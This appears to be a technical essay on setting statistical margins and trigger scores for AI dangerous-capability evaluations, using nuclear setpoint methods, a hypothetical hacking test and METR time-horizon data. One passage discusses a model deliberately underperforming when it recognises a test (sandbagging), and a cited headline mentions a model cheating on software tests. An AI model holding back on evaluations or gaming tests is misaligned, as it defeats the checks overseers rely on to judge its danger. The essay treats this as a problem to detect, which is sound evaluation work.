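| 50 exercises, 5 runs each | 5.9 points | 9.7 points | 50.3% |
| 50 exercises, 1 run each | 7.1 | 11.6 | 48.4% |
| 50 exercises, unlimited runs | 5.5 | 9.1 | 50.9% |
| 200 exercises, 5 runs each | 3.2 | 5.2 | 54.8% |
| 50 exercises on 10 shared servers, 5 runs each | 9.6 | 15.8 | 44.2% |

Running the test five times instead of once reduces the margin by 2 points, and unlimited further runs would reduce it by only another half a point. Using four times as many exercises nearly halves the margin. The reduction is slightly less than half because errors from the graders and the infrastructure stay the same size however many exercises the test has, and those two errors alone would require a margin of 2.3 points.

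The last row is the most likely to surprise a developer. It assumes five exercises per server and a correlation of 0.3 between the results of two exercises on the same server. The correlation adds 4 × 0.3 × 0.24 / 50, or 0.0058, to the variance, which is more than everything in step 2. A company that overlooked the grouping would set its trigger at 50.3% and believe that it would miss a model at the danger level 5% of the time, when it would actually miss one about 16% of the time.

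### Adding the biases

Suppose the company compares its grader with a panel of experts and finds that the grader lowers scores by 3 points near the danger level. A model with a true level of 60% will then score 57% on average, so the first trigger moves from 50.3% to 47.3%. The company adds the full 3 points to the margin, outside the square root. Putting them inside would add only 1.2 points, because it would treat the error as random, sometimes raising scores and sometimes lowering them.

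If the company later repairs the grader, it should recalculate the margin and trigger score. In the 2014 draft, the NRC staff treated reducing the margin as optional after accuracy improved, since the old setting remained safe. The drawback of keeping the old setting is that, with a trigger score of 47.3% and an unbiased grader, a model with a true level of 45% would trigger action 35% of the time.

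By the same arithmetic, a bias that raises scores would raise the trigger score. A company should raise the trigger score for this reason only if its evidence for the bias is as good as the evidence it would demand for a bias that lowers scores. Otherwise, doubtful corrections will tend to shrink the margin.

It isn't always clear whether a small average error is bias or chance. Suppose ten comparisons with experts show an average error of −1 point, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The draft allowed engineers to assert that the true average was zero, but they had to justify this and normally accept a larger standard deviation, because they must then measure the errors from zero instead of from their average. Here the standard deviation would rise from 1 to about 1.4 points. The company must therefore count the error as either bias or noise.

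The nuclear engineers disagreed about how to allow for errors that build up over time. For an instrument that may drift by 1% in six months, the NRC draft set a one-year allowance of 2%. The Nuclear Energy Institute wanted to keep the option of root-sum-square, which gives 1.4%. In comments that the institute attached, Duke Energy argued that extending a short-term figure over a long period could produce an unreasonably large allowance, which would also widen the band for later checks and so hide a deteriorating instrument.

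How to combine drift over several periods depends on whether the changes can reverse. Drift that goes up and down partly cancels, which favours root-sum-square. But after an AI company releases a model, users find better prompts and build better tools for it, and these improvements usually last. If they add 2 points every six months and the company retests once a year, it should allow 4 points rather than the 2.8 given by root-sum-square.

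### Which multiplier to use

A multiplier of 1.645 gives a 5% chance of a late trigger. The more familiar 1.96, from two-sided 95% intervals, gives 2.5%. The table shows the results for the 50-exercise test without bias. The last column shows the chance that a model with a true level of 45% triggers action.

| Multiplier | Late trigger, model at 60% | Margin | Trigger score | False trigger, model at 45% |
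|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.282 | 10% | 7.5 points | 52.5% | 11% |
| 1.645 | 5% | 9.7 | 50.3% | 19% |
| 1.960 | 2.5% | 11.5 | 48.5% | 28% |
| 2.326 | 1% | 13.7 | 46.3% | 41% |

The NRC and the Nuclear Energy Institute disputed the same choice in 2014, but the institute's appeal to precedent gives an AI company no reason to prefer 5%, and neither does statistics. The choice depends on how much worse a late trigger would be than a false one. A company that expects a late trigger to lead to deaths has good reason to choose 1% or less.

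A larger multiplier can reduce the risk only to a limited extent, though. The approximation is least reliable at the far end of the bell curve, and an unnoticed grading bias of 3 points could multiply a nominal 0.1% chance several times. Using more exercises is a better way to achieve a low risk. With 200 exercises and a multiplier of 2.326, the trigger score is 52.6%, and the chances of a late trigger at 60% and a false trigger at 45% are both about 1%.

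All of these multipliers apply only if the company knows the standard deviation. If it has estimated the standard deviation from a few repetitions, it needs a larger multiplier to meet the 95/95 criterion. The *Reliability & Life Testing Handbook, Volume 1* gives 2.911 for ten measurements. Suppose a company had ten separately built sets of 50 exercises, and a model's scores on them had a standard deviation of 5.9 points. The margin for one set would be 17.2 points, and the trigger score would be 42.8%.

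The company rarely has to apply the larger factor to the whole error. For exercises that a model either passes or fails, the total variance at the danger level follows from the level itself, as 0.6 × 0.4. Only the share of that variance between exercises is uncertain, and the bounding value of 11.6 points covers the worst case. The larger factor does apply to the grader and infrastructure errors, because the company can only measure them by repetition. If it estimated each from ten measurements, it would allow 2.9 points for each instead of 1.6, and the whole margin, combined by root-sum-square, would rise from 9.7 to 10.3 points.

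Uncertainty about a small term therefore matters little, and a company shouldn't spend much on reducing it. If the grader's standard deviation were 5 points instead of 1, ten measurements would leave the company seriously uncertain about the grader's error, and the allowance for the grader alone would be 14.6 points.

### How many tasks the test needs

In the main example, a model with a true level of 45% has nearly a one-in-five chance of triggering action, although it is 15 points below the danger level. Its scores have a standard error of 6.0 points, so the trigger score of 50.3% is 0.9 standard errors above its average score. Its true level would have to be about 41% or lower for the chance of a false trigger to fall below 5%. If the exercises were grouped on ten servers and the trigger score were 44.2%, a model at 45% would trigger action more than half the time.

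A company can avoid this by deciding on tolerable rates of both errors before it builds the test. Miller gives a formula for the number of questions that it takes to tell two models apart. His example is a 3-point difference, which under his assumptions takes 969 questions, and he suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000. A trigger compares one model with a fixed level and is late in one direction only, so the formula needs some changes. The second model's variance drops out, and one-sided multipliers replace the two-sided one. The errors that no number of tasks can reduce also need a term:

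number of tasks = (between-task variance + within-task variance / runs) / ((gap / (z₁ + z₂))² − shared variance)

The gap is the distance between the danger level and the true level of a safe model that should seldom trigger action. The multiplier z₁ sets the chance of a late trigger, and z₂ sets the chance of a false one. The shared variance is the squared grader error plus the squared infrastructure error.

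Suppose the company accepts a 5% chance of a late trigger for a model at 60% and a 5% chance of a false trigger for a model at 45%. Both multipliers are 1.645 and the gap is 0.15, so the first part of the denominator is (0.15/3.29)², or 0.00208. Subtracting the shared variance of 0.0002 leaves 0.00188. The numerator is 0.144 + 0.096/5, or 0.163, which gives 87 tasks. Accounting for the slightly larger variance at 45% than at 60% raises the number to nearly 90.

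The next table gives approximate numbers of tasks for other choices, all with five runs per task and a 5% chance of a late trigger.

| True level of the safe model | 20% false triggers | 10% false triggers | 5% false triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 50 | 70 | 90 |
| 50% | 120 | 170 | 230 |
| 55% | 810 | 1,800 | over 5,000 |

The two shared errors make the numbers in the bottom row so large. The 1-point errors from graders and infrastructure take up most of a 5-point gap, and below about 4.7 points no number of tasks would bring both kinds of mistake down to 5%. A company that wants to separate models at 55% and 60% should first improve its grading and its servers. Without the two shared errors, about 720 tasks would be enough.

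Running each task fewer times requires more tasks but fewer attempts in total. With one run each, the target in the first row and last column takes about 130 tasks and 130 attempts, compared with 90 tasks and 450 attempts with five runs each. For specialist hacking exercises, building 40 extra tasks may cost far more than running 320 extra attempts.

All these rates apply to one test of one model. A company that tests a series of models, or the same model repeatedly, gets more chances to make each mistake.

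### Rounding and very low danger levels

A test of 50 exercises with one run each gives scores only in steps of 2 points. Without the grader and infrastructure errors, the margin would be 11.4 points and the trigger score 48.6%. The nearest attainable scores are 48% and 50%, or 24 and 25 successes. For a model at 60%, the exact binomial chance of a late trigger is 5.7% if the company acts at 25 or more successes and 3.1% if it acts at 24 or more. A company that has promised to keep this chance to at most 5% must therefore choose 24.

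Rounding down is always the safe direction for a capability trigger. Rounding up for a tidier number, or to the nearest step when that step is higher, reduces the margin. The utility DTE, in comments attached to the Nuclear Energy Institute's letter, asked the NRC to specify how many decimal places to use and which direction of rounding was safe.

If the danger level is low, a short test may have no usable trigger score. By the earlier calculation for zero successes, a test for a danger level of 5% needs at least 59 exercises. With 50, even a trigger at the first success would be late too often, so the company must add exercises or act without waiting for a success.

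### Where the reactor comparison fails

For a reactor, engineers subtract the margin from a number that comes from physics, through the accident analysis that ISA (2000) describes. The analysis can be wrong, but other engineers can repeat it, and its result is a pressure or a temperature, which means the same thing in any plant. The meaning of "a true success rate of 60% on these exercises" depends on which exercises the company chose. If it replaced ten easy exercises with ten hard ones, the same model might score 50%, and the old danger level would no longer correspond to the same ability.

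The 60% figure can't be calculated from damage on real networks either, so experts have to judge it. One panel might choose 50% and another 70%, a difference about twice the margin for random error. The NRC staff wanted setpoint methods so explicit that analysts working independently would reach the same conclusions. An AI company can't yet meet that standard for the danger level, but it can for the margin, since anyone with the same data will get 9.7 points.

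The reactor calculation also starts from a number that is already quite cautious, as NuScale Power pointed out in its comments on the draft. A plant's limit on cooling water temperature, for example, assumes that the largest accident demand coincides with a failed component, a worn pump, a badly fouled heat exchanger, the hottest weather and the lowest reservoir. NuScale argued that small instrument errors have little effect on safety compared with these assumptions.

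A reactor that trips slightly beyond its analytical limit will usually still be far from damage. An AI company's danger level has a similar reserve only if the company deliberately set it below the point at which it expects serious harm. Otherwise, a late trigger means that a dangerous model has passed.

Finally, unlike a pressure gauge, which is built to measure the pressure itself, an AI test measures only what a model does under one setup. The difference between that and what the model could do is seldom random.

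### Errors that need their own allowance

Weak elicitation means the testers fail to bring out the model's full ability, perhaps because they gave it poor tools or too little time. Bjarnason and colleagues found a difference of nearly 29 points between two scaffolds, which is three times the margin in the example. More runs with the weaker scaffold would not reveal this difference.

A company can estimate this error by comparing its usual setup with the best one known, preferably on the new model itself. Suppose the best setup adds 8 points but is too expensive for the full test. With the 3-point grading bias, the trigger score becomes 60 − 8 − 3 − 9.7, or 39.3%. The two biases now lower the trigger score by 11 points, more than the 9.7 points for random error.

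If both allowances are accurate, they cause no extra false triggers. A model with a true level of 45% would score about 34% on average and exceed 39.3% about as often as it exceeded 50.3% before. But if the allowances were cautious guesses and neither bias exists, the same model would trigger action 83% of the time. It is therefore worth measuring a large bias rather than relying on a bounding value.

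A margin can't cover deliberate underperformance, because the model itself controls the size of the error. A model that recognises a test and holds back could score 50% or 5%, and there is no reason to expect the shortfall to stay within a fixed number of points. The company therefore needs separate evidence that the model was trying. It could examine the model's recorded reasoning, or briefly train the model on similar exercises, after which a sudden jump in the score would be suspicious. If that evidence is missing, the company should treat the test as invalid, since lowering the trigger score by another 10 points wouldn't solve the problem.

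The danger level should account for any mismatch between the test and real harm. If the practice servers have no defenders, a 60% success rate on them may correspond to a much lower rate on a guarded network. If the exercises leave out the methods that real attackers find most useful, it may correspond to a higher one. The people who choose the danger level have to weigh this, and they should record how many points they allowed for it. Otherwise the team that sets the margin may allow for the same mismatch again, or each team may assume the other has allowed for it.

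### Why a random margin is still worth stating

Stating the margin as 9.7 points may suggest that the company understands its errors much better than it does, since elicitation alone can change a score by 29 points and the danger level is a matter of opinion. This is a fair objection to the decimal place, and a published trigger score of 50% would be just as good.

The company needs a margin for random error even if the danger level is exactly right, the elicitation is perfect and the model is doing its best. Without that margin, it would still miss about half of all models at the danger level. Weak elicitation and deliberate underperformance lower scores further, so the trigger needs to be even further below the danger level to account for them.

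The nuclear documents also treat this margin as a minimum. The ISA standard, in a footnote that the NRC quotes in its 2021 guide, calls the space for instrument uncertainty the "required minimal allowance". The 2014 draft distinguished the limiting setpoint, the least cautious setting a plant may use, from the nominal setpoint, which the plant aims for and which may be further from danger. The 50.3% trigger score corresponds to the limiting setpoint. It is the highest score the company can defend on statistical grounds alone, and the company is free to choose a lower one.

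A company may reply that its danger level already includes a reserve. For example, it might believe that serious harm begins at 70% but set the level in its rule at 60% to be safe. Those 10 points can replace a separate margin, since they slightly exceed 9.7, but only if they are reserved for random error. The company would be counting them three times if it also relied on them to cover weak elicitation and the missing defenders.

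To rule this out, the company should write down what each part of the distance is for. In its draft, the NRC asked plants to record the basis for the analytical limit, the assumed distribution of each error, the source of the data and the reason for treating each error as random or as a bias. For the example with both biases, the record would need to list only the danger level of 60% and the experts' reasons for it, 8 points for elicitation, 3 for grading and 9.7 for random error at a 5% chance of a late trigger. An outsider who thinks 8 points is too little for elicitation could then change that figure and recalculate the trigger score.

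## Testing successive models on the same tasks

The margin of 9.7 points limits the chance of a late trigger to 5% for one test of one model. But a company will probably reuse its 50 exercises on several checkpoints (saved copies of a model in training), the finished model and its successors. Each test brings new run-to-run noise, while the error from the choice of exercises stays the same because the company drew them only once.

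### An unlucky set of exercises

In the main example, the choice of exercises contributes 5.4 points to the standard error, and the runs, graders and servers together contribute about 2.4. About 7% of possible exercise sets would be at least 8 points too hard. If the company has drawn a set that is exactly 8 points too hard, a model with a true level of 60% averages 52% on it, and later models also lose about 8 points. This leaves 1.7 points of the margin, so every model at the danger level has a 24% chance of a late trigger.

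Retesting doesn't reveal the problem, because fifty more runs on the same questions would still give about 52%. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) makes the same point about training curves, which show a model's score at successive checkpoints. A curve can look smooth and still be wrong at every point, because every point comes from the same questions. About 3.5% of possible question sets are too hard by more than the whole margin. With one of those sets, extra runs only make it more certain that the trigger will come late.

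The table shows what happens when a company tests several models that are all exactly at the danger level.

| | New exercises for each model | Same exercises for all |
|---|---|---|
| At least one late trigger in five models | 23% | 11% |
| Late triggers for all five | 3 in 10 million | 1.3% |
| Late trigger for the second model, if the first was late | 5% | 53% |

When a company tests successive models on the same exercises, its failures to detect dangerous models in time come in clusters. After missing one dangerous model, it will more likely than not miss the next one too, whereas it would almost certainly catch the next one if it drew new exercises.

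A set that is 8 points too easy tends to trigger action too early. A model with a true level of 45% would trigger it 87% of the time instead of 19%. The company would notice the repeated delays and look for a fault in the test. A set that is too hard triggers action late, which causes no delay, so companies are less likely to find and repair it.

These figures assume that a hard set is equally hard for every model. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) points out that models can differ systematically in which questions favour them, so part of the error changes from model to model. Much of the error is probably still shared, and METR says the errors in its own estimates are correlated across models.

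### Reducing the shared error

The company could draw new exercises for every model, so that an unlucky draw affects only one test. But specialists would have to write 50 exercises each time, and the new ones might be harder than the old. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes an AI application whose test grew from 59 to 133 scenarios. Its success rate fell over 38 test runs because the added scenarios were harder. Harder exercises on a hacking test could hide a real gain in ability, so the company should also run an older model on the new exercises. Replacing ten exercises per release would take less work and would remove an unlucky set after five releases.

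A larger set of exercises reduces the error for all later models. With 200 exercises, the error from the choice of exercises is 2.7 points, and the chance that the set is 8 points too hard falls from 7% to about 0.1%. The company pays for the extra 150 exercises only once, so the expense is easier to justify the longer it expects to use the test.

The company can also calibrate the set on older models whose true levels it knows from a much larger test. Suppose three such models have true levels of 40%, 50% and 55% but score 33%, 41% and 48% on the 50 exercises. These scores are too low by 7.7 points on average, so the company can add 7.7 points to the next model's score. If the models' success rates on individual exercises have a correlation of 0.8, this reduces the standard error from 5.7 points to about 3.6, not counting error from graders, servers or the known levels. The calibration takes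 750 extra attempts, and it makes most sense when the larger test is too expensive to run on every new model.

Item response models, which come from research on school examinations, calibrate each exercise separately. In the simplest, the Rasch model,

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

A model succeeds half the time on an exercise whose difficulty equals its ability, and 73% of the time if its ability is one unit higher. Once many models have attempted the exercises, software can estimate all the difficulties and abilities together. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) then estimates a new model's ability from the exercises it attempts, so 40% on a hard set gives a higher estimate than 40% on an easy one. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) puts different sets of questions on one scale by using models that answered all of them.

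This method is least reliable for models near the danger level, where a trigger most depends on it. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) warns that the calibration assumes a reference panel that covers the new model's range of ability, which nobody can guarantee for future models. The first model to reach a danger level may well be stronger than any on the panel. The proposed solution is to generate new questions near the limit of the new model's ability and attach them to the existing scale.

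Item response models also compare exercises only with each other. If all the exercises leave out a method that real attackers often use, the calibration can't reveal the omission.

### Comparing two models on the same exercises

Wang compares two models to two people who take exams. If one scores 50% this year and the other scored 60% last year, last year's exam may have been easier. If both took the same exam, the 10-point difference is stronger evidence. Miller gives the standard error of such a paired difference:

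standard error of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × r × SE₁ × SE₂)

SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two scores, and r is the correlation between the two models' results across the exercises. With five runs of 50 exercises, each score has a standard error of 5.7 points. If r is 0.7, the standard error of the difference is 4.4 points. If the models had attempted different exercises, r would be zero and the standard error would be 8.1 points.

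The next table assumes, as before, a correlation of 0.8 between the models' true success rates on individual exercises. It leaves out grader and server errors, most of which also cancel if the company tests both models in the same week with the same graders.

| Runs of each exercise | One model's level | Difference, same exercises | Difference, separate exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9 points | 7.1 points | 9.8 points |
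| 5 | 5.7 | 4.4 | 8.1 |
| 25 | 5.4 | 3.6 | 7.7 |

With a single run of each model, the difference between their scores is no more certain than either score alone. Wang found that on many real benchmarks, the variance of the paired difference was about equal to the variance of one model's score. Pairing removes the error that both models share, but each model's own run-to-run noise remains. Extra runs reduce that noise, so they are well worth doing in a comparison, even though they barely improve the estimate of a single model's level.

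On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming questions, Wang reports that the smallest statistically significant difference between typical pairs of models is 11 points without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with pairing and averaging over repeated runs. Pairing still can't separate models that are very close. Zhou and colleagues used paired comparisons and could not tell apart the models in 12 of 15 neighbouring pairs.

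### Triggers relative to an earlier model

A company can base its rule on the more precise difference in scores, acting when a new model beats a named older model by a stated number of points. This works only if the company knows the older model's true level from better evidence than the shared test.

Suppose a large separate test has shown that the older model's true level is 45%. A newer model would then reach the danger level of 60% with a true gain of 15 points. If the measured gain has a standard error of 4.4 points, the margin is 7.2 points, so the company acts on a measured gain of 7.8 points or more. With an ordinary trigger score, the same test would need a margin of 9.4 points. Neither margin includes grader and server errors.

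If the older model's level has a standard error of 3 points, the margin grows to 8.7 points. If that standard error is above about 3.7 points, the relative trigger is worse than the ordinary one. The relative trigger also has no advantage if the older model's level comes from the same 50 exercises, because adding the measured difference to the old score gives the new score. A year of public use without a serious incident suggests that the older model is below the danger level, but not how far below.

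The company must also compare every new model with the same older model. If it compares each release with the one before, five true gains of 5 points would take its models from 45% to 70%, although no single gain comes near 15 points.

### What repeated checks do to the two mistakes

If a safe model has a 5% chance of a false trigger at each check, the chance of at least one false trigger in ten independent checks is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Checks that use the same exercises are not independent, which lowers this chance. In the main example, ten equally capable checkpoints with a true level of about 41% would produce at least one false trigger about 14% of the time. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, found a similar effect in simulations, where six comparisons among four equally good models gave at least one false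 finding 19% of the time, compared with 26% for independent comparisons.

The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of checks. It reduced Mandujano Reyes's 19% to 4%. On real data from six models and 1,497 questions, three of five apparently significant differences remained significant after the correction. For simultaneous confidence intervals on tests with fewer than 100 items, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends the slightly less strict Šidák correction.

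A company should be careful with both, because they make false triggers less likely but late ones more likely. Correcting for ten checkpoints would raise the trigger score from 50.3% to about 56%. The first checkpoint to reach the danger level would then fail to trigger action about a quarter of the time instead of 5%.

The company may do better to keep the lower trigger score and make the first response small, such as a second test on new exercises before any major step. If it takes that step only when both scores reach their triggers, the second test adds its own 5% chance of a late trigger, which brings the total to almost 10% unless the company lowers both trigger scores.

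The same trade-off arises when a company uses several benchmarks for one capability. The table assumes five benchmarks, each with a 5% chance of a late trigger for a dangerous model and a 5% chance of a false trigger for a safe one. The last two columns assume the errors have a correlation of 0.5.

| Company acts if | Late, independent | False, independent | Late, correlated | False, correlated |
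|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one benchmark triggers | under 0.0001% | 23% | 0.2% | 17% |
| At least three trigger | 0.1% | 0.1% | 2% | 2% |
| All five trigger | 23% | under 0.0001% | 17% | 0.2% |

Correlation between benchmarks makes both kinds of error about 17 times as common under the three-out-of-five rule, which otherwise looks like the best one. Benchmarks that share a weak scaffold or use the same kind of exercise can easily all miss the same dangerous model.

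In *The Price of Correlated Tests*, Pollanen (2026) calculated how many more tests a developer needs when errors are correlated. The developer releases a model only if it passes every test, so one failed test stops it, as under an "any one" rule. Each test passes a flawed model 30% of the time and fails a good one 5% of the time, and there are 100 flawed models for every good one. For 99% of released models to be good, the developer needs 8 tests if their errors are independent, 74 at a correlation of 0.3 and 5,182 at 0.5. Fewer than one in ten good models would pass all 5,182 tests.

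Those numbers depend heavily on the assumed ratio of 100 to 1, which is far from the usual situation with a danger level. But Pollanen also shows how much the expected number of flawed releases depends on the correlation. In a second example, with 12 tests and 500 checkpoints, 490 of them flawed, the expected number of flawed models released is 0.4 at a correlation of 0.2 and 4.3 at a correlation of 0.4. Public leaderboards can't supply the right correlation, because differences in the models' overall quality make their scores more correlated than their errors.

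If the benchmarks cover different dangers, the company shouldn't count votes across them. A model that can write new malware but can't break into networks may still be dangerous, so each benchmark needs its own trigger. Pollanen likewise doesn't apply rules that tolerate a few failures to requirements that are each mandatory.

### Looking at the results before the test is over

Testers often check the score during a test and stop when the answer seems clear, but each check adds another chance that random error will mislead them. With the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors, five evenly spaced checks raise a nominal 5% error rate to about 14%. In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated six equally accurate models and checked their ranking 200 times. Ordinary methods with a nominal 5% error rate produced at least one false statement in 30% to 51% of the simulations.

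False triggers become more common if the company stops testing at the first high score and acts on it, while late triggers become more common if it stops at the first low score and declares the model safe.

Group sequential tests, which medical researchers use in clinical trials, solve this by fixing the number of looks in advance and applying a stricter multiplier at each. In Pocock's version, the multiplier is about 2.41 for five looks. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applies Pocock's version to AI benchmarks. One of its stopping rules ends the test once a model's score can be placed above or below a fixed threshold with confidence, which is what a trigger requires. On a leaderboard of 206 models that handle images and text, stopping once the interval narrowed to plus or minus 2.5 points saved 80% of the computation.

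Other methods let the tester check the results after every exercise. Khosravi and Huo explain theirs with an imaginary gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets against a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the bets are fair or unfavourable, and the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. If it reaches 20, the tester can reject the hypothesis, however many times the results have been checked.

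For the hacking test, the hypothesis is that the model's true level is 60% or higher. The gambler's money grows by half after each failed exercise and shrinks by a third after each solved one. This is a fair bet if the true level is exactly 60%, since 0.4 × 3/2 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 1. The money passes 20 units when failures outnumber successes by eight. The company can then declare the model below the danger level, but it must act if the exercises run out first. Even with unlimited exercises, a model at the danger level would reach eight more failures than successes only about 4% of the time.

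A model with a true level of 40% would need about 40 exercises on average, compared with about 65 in a fixed test with a 5% chance of each mistake. A model at 20% would need about 13. A model at 55% would rarely be cleared, so this rule suits companies that expect most of their models to be far below the danger level.

These guarantees cover repeated looks at one model, with exercises drawn at random. They don't remove the error that successive models share when the company reuses its exercises. *CELEUS* (2026) treats the two problems separately. It allots one part of the permitted error to the exercises in the pool that the model hasn't attempted, and another to the difference between the pool and the wider population. Testing the model on more of the pool reduces only the error from unattempted exercises.

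### Picking one checkpoint out of many

When a company tests many checkpoints and reports the highest score, that score is usually too high, because the top checkpoint tends to be lucky as well as good. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) approximates the average excess for K equally good candidates as τ × √(2 ln K), where τ is the typical size of the errors they do not share. In the main example τ is 2.4 points, so the formula gives 5.2 points for ten checkpoints, but it overestimates the excess for so few candidates, and the exact figure is 3.7 points. Using the full standard error of 5.9 points for τ would be wrong, because an easy set of exercises raises all ten scores and doesn't help any one checkpoint to win.

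Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this bias on public leaderboards. They repeatedly drew smaller samples of tasks from each benchmark, ranked the models on each one, and measured how much the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full set. After scaling for the sample size, they found that the top score of 79.2% on SWE-bench Verified was about 0.9 points too high. The record on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the bias ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

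For a trigger, reporting the highest score is the safer mistake because it only makes the company act a little early. Choosing the lowest makes a late trigger more likely. If a company has ten checkpoints at the danger level and releases the one with the lowest hacking score, its chance of a late trigger is about 14% instead of 5%.

Testers who try twenty scaffolds on a new model should choose among them on one set of exercises and measure the model on another. Otherwise a comparison with an older model that had only one scaffold will exaggerate the gain. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) recommends the same separation for developers who search for the best prompt.

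The bias also builds up when a developer makes one change after another and keeps each one that seems to work. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a change that lowers true performance by one standard deviation of the measurement noise. When such a change looks good enough to keep, its measured effect is too favourable by about 1.5 standard deviations on average. In experiments with successive versions of an agent, *PACE* (2026) found that 33% to 53% of the changes accepted under a simple rule of this kind were not real improvements. A test based on the gambler's method accepted the one real improvement and none of the false ones.

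If a company repeatedly retrains a model to lower its hacking score and keeps each version that scores lower, it will tend to keep versions that scored low partly by chance. The final score will then tend to understate the model's hacking ability, which could hide that the model has reached the trigger score. The company should compare the final version with the trigger score only on exercises that it didn't use to choose between versions.

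## Margins in hours: METR's time horizons

The hacking test is invented, but METR has run a real suite of tasks on successive models since 2025. It publishes its results, its code and many of its doubts. It reports scores in hours instead of percentages, which changes how a margin works.

### From successes and failures to hours

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with 50% probability. Task length is the time a human needs, and it serves as a measure of difficulty. A model with a 2-hour horizon usually finishes a 2-hour task much faster than a human would.

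The current suite has 228 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest takes a human a second and the longest less than 30 hours. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to do them and takes the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would. For the others, researchers estimate the time.

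The model attempts each task about six to eight times. METR then fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. The formula resembles the Rasch model, with ln h as the ability and ln t as the difficulty. The horizon for any other success rate p follows from the same curve:

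horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

A model's 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is h × (1/4)^(1/β), where h is its 50% horizon and β is how steeply its success curve falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 162 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.82. On this curve, the model has a 29% chance of completing an 8-hour task.

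METR calculates the confidence interval with a hierarchical bootstrap. It draws task families at random with replacement, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task, and refits the curve. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the interval. The interval therefore accounts for the grouping of tasks into families and for error from sampling tasks.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and 3 hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts would give new information only about the mixed third.

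### How wide the intervals are

The table gives some of METR's estimates with their 95% intervals. The last two columns show the upper end of the interval divided by the estimate, and the estimate divided by the lower end.

| Model and suite | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Upper ratio | Lower ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, old suite | 2.7 hours | 1.3–5.8 hours | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, old suite | 4.8 | 1.8–21.1 | 4.4 | 2.6 |
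| Claude Opus 4.5, new suite | 5.3 | 2.8–12.2 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, new suite | 12 | 5–66 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, new suite | at least 16 | 8.5–55 | 3.4 | 1.9 |

The two rows for Opus 4.5 show how adding tasks can narrow the interval. In January 2026, METR enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take humans 8 hours or more from 14 to 31. The upper end of the interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. METR has since corrected an error in its method, and its data file now gives an estimate of 4.9 hours with an interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

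Opus 4.6 then solved some of the hardest tasks, and the interval widened again. METR can find an upper limit only if a model fails enough tasks, and Opus 4.6 failed few. Joel Becker of METR said that adding or removing a single task could have changed the model's estimate from 14.5 hours to 8 or 20 (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). His colleague David Rein wrote that the measurement is "extremely noisy".

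Mythos Preview's interval is narrower than Opus 4.6's, but this is no reason to trust it more. Only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, so the upper end depends heavily on those five and on the assumed shape of the curve.

### Dividing instead of subtracting

For time horizons, the company should divide the danger level by a ratio instead of subtracting a margin as it does for percentage scores, because the errors in horizons grow with the estimate. On the new suite, the interval for Opus 4.5 extends 2.5 hours below the estimate and 6.8 hours above it, but the two sides are similar as ratios. The estimate is 1.9 times the lower bound, and the upper bound is 2.3 times the estimate.

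Suppose, for illustration, that the danger level is a 50% horizon of 20 hours, and that the company acts when the upper end of a model's interval reaches it. With a ratio of 2.3, the company would act at an estimate of 20/2.3, or 8.7 hours. With Mythos Preview's ratio of 55/16, or about 3.4, that threshold falls to 5.8 hours. With the old suite's ratio of 4.4, it would have been about 4.5 hours.

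A company that subtracted 6.8 hours instead would set its trigger at 13.2 hours. For an estimate of 13.2 hours, an interval with the same ratio would reach 30 hours, far above the danger level.

These intervals are two-sided, so they correspond to a 2.5% chance of a late trigger. For a 5% chance, the company can raise the ratio to the power 1.645/1.96, provided the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. This lowers the ratio from 2.3 to 2.0 and moves the trigger to about 10 hours.

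One could also argue for the lower ratio, because the lower end of the bootstrap interval describes how low a dangerous model might score. Mythos Preview's lower ratio of 1.9 would put the trigger at 10.6 hours. But this assumes that the bootstrap correctly represents the errors of a 20-hour model, even though it draws on only five tasks of 16 hours or more. The upper ratio is more cautious.

The same rules for combining errors apply here if the company works with logarithms. It expresses each independent random error as a ratio, combines the logarithms of those ratios by root-sum-square, and multiplies the margin by each known bias in full.

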